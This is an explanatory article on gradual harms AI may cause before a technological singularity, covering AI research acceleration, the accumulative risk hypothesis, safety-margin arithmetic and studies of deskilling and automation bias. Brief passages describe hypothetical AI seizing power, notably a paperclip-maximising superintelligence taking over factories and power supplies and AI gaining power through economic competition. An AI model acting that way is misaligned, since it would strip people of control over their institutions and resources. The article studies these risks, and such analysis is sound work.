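# Problems AI may cause before the technological singularity, and why some may be recognised only afterwards

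## The period before the singularity and the kinds of harm it may bring

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Most writing about its dangers concerns that point or what comes after it. AI may also do serious harm earlier, while people still run the institutions that could respond, and some of that harm may go unrecognised until much later. Much of the earlier harm could build up gradually through many small effects, unlike a decisive catastrophe, which would do irreversible damage in a single abrupt event.

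The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism usually proposed for the singularity in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a superior successor, which could build another, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge mainly argued that human models of the future would stop working once greater-than-human minds drove events. An intelligence explosion is the best-known route to the singularity, though Vinge also considered others, such as the biological enhancement of people.

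People disagree about whether either will happen. For Good's argument to hold, AI must do more than help AI researchers. Suppose that one doubling of AI's abilities multiplies the speed of research by *s*, and that the next doubling takes *d* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *d/s* times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if *s* is larger than *d* and slow down if it is smaller, however much researchers value the help. Nobody has measured the two numbers well, and they may change as AI improves.

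### Where AI stands in late 2026

The period before the singularity is better divided by what AI systems can do than by calendar dates, because forecasts of AI have shifted by years within a few months. A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not harm has yet occurred. Near-term hazards come from systems that answer questions and carry out bounded tasks, while people choose the tasks and can still check the results if they make the effort. Medium-term hazards arise only once AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, run whole projects and people approve work they can no longer check in detail. The two stages can overlap, since software development may reach the later one long before nursing does.

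By December 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures this by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives this time as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with few tasks hard enough to find its upper limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these abilities are still getting harder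 to measure.

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, based on figures the two companies released about their internal use of AI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks at the same success rate are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. This gap is a serious objection to forecasts that date the singularity by extrapolating benchmark results. It is a much weaker objection to predictions of near-term harm, because a tool that handles only short tasks can still change how a billion people write, study and look things up.

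AI also does a growing share of AI research, the loop Good had in mind. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's main finding, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with human researchers still in control. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, and an entry in METR's *Notes* cites Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Progress has evidently sped up far less than coding has. OpenAI, writing about its own research, offers a reason: as some tasks are automated, those that resist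 automation take up more of researchers' time and hold back the rest. Computing power is also a limit, according to OpenAI.

Even the factor of 1.9 is hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A blogger, nostalgebraist, points out in a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, the year the company introduced reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The loop exists, but people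 outside the companies don't know how strong it is, and the companies may not know either.

### How short the period might be

The most striking public evidence for a short period concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. To test the result, researchers take *N* tokens of text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. The score, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

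*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, scored how well its models predicted the company's own code, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%. That increase sounds modest, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

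*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but cannot say what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

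There are several reasons not to extrapolate from the steep part of the line. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and less to automation. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ordinary human research produced results at once. If so, the steep part reflects a backlog being cleared, and the line should flatten again. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

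Mowshowitz also notes that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the gain in those years came from later stages of training, which the score leaves out, as Anthropic's chief science officer also stresses (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss is therefore an unreliable measure of how fast AI is advancing, and can understate the pace as well as overstate it.

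Still, the possibility that this period will last only a few years has become hard to dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion seemed likely to come in 2027 after all. Mother Jones contrasted his view with that of critics who take AI seriously but doubt that its progress will run away. They argue that recent gains depended on huge flows of money and computing power that may not continue, and that greater skill at AI research might not be enough to start an explosion. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which view is right.

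### When a harm begins and when people recognise it

The length of the period matters because people recognise a harm only some time after it begins. Once the harm has begun, there comes a point when data could show it, if somebody collected and examined them. Later, people generally agree that the harm is happening and what causes it. A remedy usually takes effect last. The recognition lag is the time from the beginning of the harm to that general agreement.

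For the hole in the ozone layer, the recognition lag was about ten years, and the remedy took roughly another ten to start working. In the late 1970s chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, began to destroy much of the ozone over Antarctica each spring. Data could show the loss within a few years, because a British research station had measured ozone there since the 1950s and NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had done so since 1978, although the satellite's processing software flagged the lowest readings as suspect. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the British figures in 1985, and by 1988 aircraft measurements had persuaded most scientists that chlorofluorocarbons were to blame. Governments had by then signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the gases from 1989, but chlorine lingers in the upper air, and its level over Antarctica began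 to fall only around 2000.

This was a favourable case because the instruments were already in place, the harm could be measured as a single physical quantity, and two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, had warned about the gases in 1974. Few of the suspected harms of AI have any of these advantages.

People will recognise a harm before the singularity only if its recognition lag, the time between its start and its discovery, ends first. A harm that began in 2025 with a lag as short as the ozone hole's would come to light around 2035. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, that would be eight years after the singularity, and any remedy would come later still. If the singularity is decades away or never comes, people will recognise the harm in time to act, although it will have grown in the meantime. In both cases they face what some call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting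 on limited evidence and waiting until action may come too late.

Nobody can calculate a recognition lag until the harm has been recognised, and some suspected harms will turn out never to have existed. AI could also shorten the lag by finding patterns in medical or economic records that no team of people would have had time to look for.

### Earlier lists of hazards

In *Risks of the Journey to the Singularity*, a 2017 book chapter, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy considered how AI systems indifferent to human values might come to hold power. This could happen abruptly, through rapid self-improvement, or gradually, through ordinary economic competition, as machines took over more of the work. The gradual route requires no technical breakthrough, and each step may look like a sound business decision.

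In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) complained that people tend to imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, arriving in a world much like the present one. Yet almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. Kokotajlo therefore brainstormed a long list of possible changes and marked each by what it could affect, such as when AGI arrives, how hard it is to make safe, policy, and how chaotic the world becomes. The list includes tools that persuade people regardless of evidence, a decline in society's ability to identify problems and agree on the truth, and technology that wastes ever more of people's time. It also includes code-completion software and powerful theorem provers, both of which have since arrived.

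A button on the page generated random futures from the probabilities the reader entered. It treated the entries as independent, which Kokotajlo acknowledged as a major limitation, since better persuasion tools, for instance, would make a decay in public reasoning more likely. The page is also limited as a guide to harm in general, because Kokotajlo chose entries for their relevance to AI safety and policy. A change that hurt many people without affecting AGI would not have qualified.

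Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers why some AI-driven changes might come before others and why the order would matter. It compares three paths. On the first, a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly brings superintelligence to a world that otherwise looks familiar. On the second, AI spreads through the economy first. People learn by trial and error to handle AI agents, but many lose their jobs and wealth concentrates. On the third, AI first becomes background infrastructure that people use to find information and make decisions. The right precautions depend on the path. Preparing to automate safety research suits the first, while the third calls for ways to measure how trustworthy AI tools are.

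Forethought thinks people should prepare for changes that come before AGI, even if AGI matters most. It argues that technology rarely advances in great jumps, so systems short of AGI should be able to change a good deal, and that earlier changes are easier to predict. Only people alive before the first change can prepare for it, whereas later problems will attract more attention and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. The argument is strongest where an early change affects people's ability to deal with later ones, as a loss of reliable information would. It is weaker if AGI comes so soon that the other changes have no time to unfold, and the loss data from 2026 make that harder to rule out than when Forethought wrote. Forethought is more confident that the order of the changes matters than it is in any particular order.

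The hazards that could build up during this period fall into five groups.

| Hazard | How harm could build up |
|---|---|
| Lost skills, weaker judgement and emotional dependence | People practise less, defer more and turn to AI for company |
| Fewer entry-level jobs and less income for workers | Firms hire fewer beginners, and more of the gains go to owners of capital |
| Less reliable public knowledge | False or poor material accumulates faster than people can check it |
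| Hidden weaknesses in software, encryption and groups of AI agents | Flaws spread through systems that many others depend on |
| Weaker human influence over companies, governments and culture | Institutions need people less and so respond to them less |

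## How small harms can add up to a large one

A society can live with some lost skills, some unreliable information and some insecure software. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that many such harms could together do as much damage as a hostile superintelligence. The argument, which other philosophers have since taken up and criticised, concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects.

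In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, "abrupt large-scale events" lead to extinction or permanent decline. The standard example is a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's factories and power supplies to make more. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This second route doesn't require a superintelligence, so all of it could happen before the singularity.

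### From a disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It begins with a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model, which spreads through a network of programs that depend on that model. The effects then cascade, growing as they spread, either because other systems build on faulty output or because a feedback loop amplifies them. Such loops also occur in politics, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, the system may reach a threshold, where one more small disturbance abruptly changes its state, as rising pressure eventually shatters a glass.

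In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one part of society, such as finance or the news, and those parts then disturb one another. Each disturbance also leaves society less able to correct the next. A decisive catastrophe goes through the same steps, but from a single source that reaches everything at once and meets no effective resistance.

Engineers are familiar with the way small failures can combine and spread. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, a software bug silenced the alarms in a control room, and the failure spread until some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Most of them had it back within two days. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a cascade from which there is no recovery, and such cases are not examples of one.

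The paper illustrates how small harms can add up with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

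Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Riots follow, and long-standing distrust makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems that had seemed minor spread to hospitals and communications. Governments with crises at home fail to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

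Kasirzadeh made up the numbers for the story and attaches no probability to it. The story shows how the events could combine, but it is less convincing as evidence that small harms are enough to bring down a society. The paper's introduction describes a modest disturbance causing a fragile society to collapse, but a simultaneous cyberattack on the power grids of three continents is an enormous disturbance, and the new pathogens would endanger a healthy society too. A reader could therefore accept the whole scenario and still conclude that the priority is to prevent the cyberattack.

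### Addition, erosion and lock-in

Small harms can build up in at least three ways, and the cost of recognising them late differs a good deal between them.

Some small harms simply add up, as in Kasirzadeh's comparison with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. If checking AI's mistakes took each of a billion users ten minutes a week, hardly anyone would complain, but the total would equal the working time of about four million full-time employees. AI may save the same people far more time than that, which would make the loss harder to see. If people found the cause ten years late, they would have lost ten years' worth of this time, but they could still prevent further losses.

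Erosion of resilience is more dangerous because it can cause almost no visible harm for years and then a great deal all at once. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as the model case in a 2025 commentary, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks, and the shortfalls did not prompt stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a shock that banks could once have survived could make many of them fail together.

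With lock-in, each step makes going back more expensive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, gives the example of railway gauges. Parliament settled a commercial dispute over the width of British track with a single act in 1846, and every mile laid afterwards made the width more expensive to change. Suppose that undoing some use of AI costs 20 at first and 10 more for each year that it spreads, and that undoing it would bring benefits worth 60. Undoing it is worthwhile for the first four years. If people take six years to recognise the harm, removing it will cost 80, and it will make sense to leave it in place, even though they would have been better off never starting.

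Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives an early account of irreversible decline. It sorts existential disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is sudden extinction. In a whimper, an advanced "posthuman" civilisation arises but then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have almost disappeared. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition that favours those who put all their resources into expansion and none into what makes life worthwhile. Such a process may be impossible to stop once it has begun, so near-term choices could matter even if the decline takes a very long time.

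Whimpers resemble Kasirzadeh's hypothesis more in their slowness than in their mechanism, because they need no final shock and Bostrom placed them in a far more advanced world than today's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) discusses both ideas as related to its own argument that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

### A shrinking safety margin

Kasirzadeh's definition describes erosion followed by a shock, and a small calculation shows how that can go unnoticed. Let a society's safety margin start at 100 and lose a net 3 points a year, after whatever repairs people make. Each year brings one shock of random size, and if the shock is larger than the margin, there is a breach. Shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, so that small shocks are common and large ones rare. The chance of a breach in a year when the margin is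 *m* is then

*P* = exp(−*m*/20)

In the first year the chance is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. Losing 3 points each year multiplies the chance by exp(0.15), or about 1.16, annually, so it doubles every four to five years even though the margin shrinks at a constant rate.

| Years elapsed | Margin | Chance of a breach in the coming year | Chance of no breach so far | Chance of no breach so far if the margin had stayed at 100 |
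|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 70 | 3.0% | 86% | 93% |
| 20 | 40 | 13.5% | 44% | 87% |
| 30 | 10 | 60.7% | 1% | 82% |

A society in steady decline therefore has an 86% chance of getting through its first ten years without a breach. Suppose an observer initially thinks the margin is equally likely to be shrinking or holding steady. Ten quiet years should lower the observer's estimated chance that it is shrinking only from 50% to 48%, because a quiet decade is nearly as likely in both cases. But if the margin is shrinking, the chance that the next ten years will also be quiet is only about 51%.

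A clean record is much stronger evidence of safety when it is very long and the danger is constant. In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this to natural hazards such as comets and supervolcanoes, which people have lived with for about 2,000 centuries. If these hazards carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. Bostrom would caution that only survivors can look back at the record. With AI, the record is a few years long, and the danger, if there is one, is changing.

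The calculation is highly simplified. It uses a single number for the resilience of a whole society. It treats shocks as independent and no larger in the twentieth year than in the first, though AI might well change their size. It also omits any lasting damage from shocks that fall short of the margin, and anything people might learn from them.

The most important assumption in this example is that repair never keeps up with wear. If people noticed the decline after ten years and held the margin at 70, the yearly chance of a breach would stay at 3%, or one breach in about 33 years on average. If they rebuilt the margin to 100, the chance would fall back to 0.7%. The arithmetic doesn't show whether AI is wearing down real margins faster than people restore them.

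This suggests measuring the margin itself, where possible, as well as counting breaches. After ten years, 30% of the margin would be gone, but the count of breaches would reveal almost nothing. Central banks try to measure the margin with stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers need to develop ways to measure how vulnerable other social systems are to AI.

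### Whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment

Some of the disagreement with Kasirzadeh is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Ord defines it as "a single decisive event", the point at which humanity failed, and explicitly excludes a combination of events that is bad in total. By that definition, the outcome described by the accumulative hypothesis would not be an existential catastrophe.

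Ord applies the definition less strictly than its wording suggests. The Effective Altruism Forum post *clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that his treatment of climate change allows for a disaster that people lock in this century but that happens later. He dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return, which might pass without anyone noticing.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that needs no single moment. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the expected value of the future at an earlier and a later time, and let *E*ₓ be what the expected value would be, at the earlier time, if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. An existential catastrophe has occurred between the two times if

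*E*₁ − *E*₂ > *α*(*E*₁ − *E*ₓ)

where *α* is a large fraction, such as a half. If *E*₁ is 100, *E*ₓ is 0 and prospects worsen by 2 points a year, the loss passes the limit in the 26th year, although no single year came anywhere near it.

Expected value here depends on objective chances, not on what people believe. Greaves describes a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes to overthrow it, but under this definition the catastrophe has already happened. Greaves mildly prefers another definition, which judges particular events by the available evidence, but a secret lock-in can count as a catastrophe under that one too.

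In practice, the definition matters less than whether stopping the trigger would have been enough. Kasirzadeh's route also ends with an event that historians could date. But if a society whose margin has fallen to 40 blocks the shock that would have destroyed it, it only gains time. It still faces a 16% chance of a breach the following year, because its margin is still low.

Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that damage now spreads fast. It doesn't support the claim that the damage would be permanent, because the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of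 the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential, and this version is much easier to believe.

### Repair and resistance

People respond to damage they notice, and if they do enough, the margin stops shrinking. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, bases his critique of Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* on this point. He argues that both describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and portray a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Countries also regulate AI differently and adopt it at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

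The charge is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative route shows a zigzag line with local recoveries. Kasirzadeh claims that the capacity for self-correction diminishes, so that repair falls behind, but offers no evidence for this. Jedlička's criticism holds on this central point.

However, resistance does not necessarily repair the harm. The textile industry mechanised despite the Luddites. In a 2025 reply to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The nearest they find is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. Unrest can also be the shock that a weakened society fails to absorb. Jedlička concedes that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before sudden unrest or revolution interrupts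 it, and that the luck of past societies is no guarantee for the future. Such a decline and upheaval resemble what Kasirzadeh describes, though Jedlička thinks the upheaval might change society's course for the better.

People may also fail to repair the harm because no single decision seems to call for it. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Deploying one more AI system adds little risk and brings clear benefits, so the rule never forbids it, even if it would forbid the whole series.

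Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics but think the rule, ideally applied, would still work. Each year's deployment makes AI harder to remove later, and they would count this "snowball effect" among the harms of that year's decision. They also argue that the growing risk must pass the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when. But a limit that nobody can locate is of little use to a regulator, so Vredenburgh's practical worry remains.

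Vredenburgh also argues that the accumulative danger would remain even if the singularity never came. If AI stopped improving for technical reasons, a decisive takeover would become less likely, but the accumulative danger depends on how widely institutions use AI and how closely their systems are connected. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model allows for this, since it covers long periods and would not treat AI as safely limited if it could still destroy humanity over centuries. This reply defends the model but does not refute Vredenburgh's point.

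### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that so many interacting harms would be impossible to track or predict. She replies that this complexity is an advantage, because the real world is complex, and that researchers can build monitoring systems, look for early warning signs and run simulations. This does not fully answer the objection, because she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, as the margin calculation shows, a decade without a catastrophe is compatible with the hypothesis being true or false. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which may be right but is not evidence for either.

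Wider use of the term "accumulative risk" has made the idea harder to test, because no single finding could count against everything the term now covers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it for mass unemployment, concentration of power and the "enfeeblement" of people, while *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to the effects of repeated conversations with chatbots.

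Narrower claims about erosion are more useful because they can be tested and found false. Someone who suspects erosion would have to name a margin, say how fast it is shrinking and show that AI is the cause. For a hospital, the margin might be how accurately its doctors read scans when their AI software is down. If that accuracy holds steady for years as they use the software more, the margin is not eroding. If it falls while patients' results on ordinary days stay good, the hospital is losing resilience, and its usual statistics would not show the loss.

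## Lost skills, weaker judgement and emotional dependence on AI

Researchers have come closest to measuring a margin of this kind in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Many hospitals now have software that draws a box around suspicious spots on the screen. The worry is deskilling, which here means that doctors could become worse at finding growths themselves because they rely on the software.

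Deskilling would begin when software that draws boxes around suspected growths improves doctors' results and they come to use it routinely. With the boxes to guide them, they would search the image less thoroughly themselves, and with less practice they would become worse at finding growths unaided. The hospital would not notice this as long as the software worked. Suppose the software misses 5% of growths and the doctor catches 60% of those, so that both miss 2% of growths. If a better version misses only 2% and the doctor now catches 30% of those, both miss 1.4%. The hospital's results have improved, although the doctor now catches only half as large a share of the growths the software misses.

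### Colonoscopy without the software

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that adopted AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after, when the doctors were using it for only some patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

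The Polish study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have caused the fall in unaided detection. Rosenbluth notes in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived. They may have paid less attention to each one. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, the detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, which is still below the old unaided rate. Yet in a randomised trial described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Either the patients or the workload in Poland had changed, or the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it.

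A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI software. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after they gave it up. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards, which is not reliably different from their starting rate.

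The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their trial could have missed a moderate loss, however. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady, but doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss.

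A temporary decline is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown a permanent one. Even a temporary decline could do harm, because a software failure may last only hours, which is too short for doctors to regain their skill.

Losing a skill matters only if someone will need it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors could now examine a heart without a stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replied that AI is different because its accuracy can change as patients and equipment change, so people must keep supervising it. Ahmad's point is stronger as long as hospitals rely on doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

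Hospitals could find out earlier by having doctors perform some procedures without the software every year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need results from about 820 unaided procedures before the software arrived and another 820 afterwards. Doctors in the Norwegian trial aimed for at least 100 in each phase, so a hospital would have to pool the results of about eight such doctors rather than test each one separately.

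### Learning with AI

Students may never acquire a skill that they hand over to a machine. In the largest trial reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), Bastani and colleagues followed about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of solutions, did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

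Even brief use of an AI assistant can leave people performing worse without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the second, participants worked on fractions for about 15 minutes. Some had an AI assistant, which they lost without warning before the last three problems. They solved 71% of these problems, against 77% in the control group. Most of the gap came from the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so that choice may not have caused the difference between these two groups. Participants also earned nothing extra for right answers, so some may have made less effort because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

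Other trials have found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of them used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Those who had it write for them showed no advantage in an essay they wrote unaided a week later.

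The results probably differ because students use the time AI saves in different ways. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, both groups studied for about the same amount of time, and the students with AI shifted some of it from writing to reading. At home, students can finish sooner instead. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

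The same researchers also found that on tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If students had previously answered 60% of such questions correctly, they would now answer about 53% correctly under supervision and 74% without it. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were improving.

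This is the clearest evidence so far of a hidden decline outside an experiment, but it is less certain than the size of the data set suggests. The result for supervised tests depends on 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The records also do not show which students used AI.

There are fewer studies of people at work. Fan also describes a trial in which software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without. Contractor and Reyes report that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. That suggests beginners' skills are more at risk, although one study of one profession is weak evidence for a general rule.

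Researchers know little about how long the losses last. In one trial with 120 participants, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later, but most researchers test people within minutes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the existing studies do not establish durable loss, and cites one in which unaided skill did not decline. Fan points out that AI companies hold records of millions of conversations but do not know what their users can do alone, while the trials measure this for at most about a thousand people at a time. Linking consenting students' usage records to supervised tests, repeated some months apart, would help researchers study more people over longer periods.

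### Accepting a machine's mistakes

People can also become less accurate while using the tool because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own knowledge or the evidence should lead them to reject it. This bias can affect fully skilled people, but deskilling makes it worse because people who can no longer do a task have little basis for checking the machine's output.

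In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. They gave them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Training in AI literacy may not be enough to prevent this, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had received such training.

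These experiments show that bad advice can mislead experts, but not that experts would do better without AI, because most of the advice in ordinary use is good. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, also reviewed by Sánchez, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

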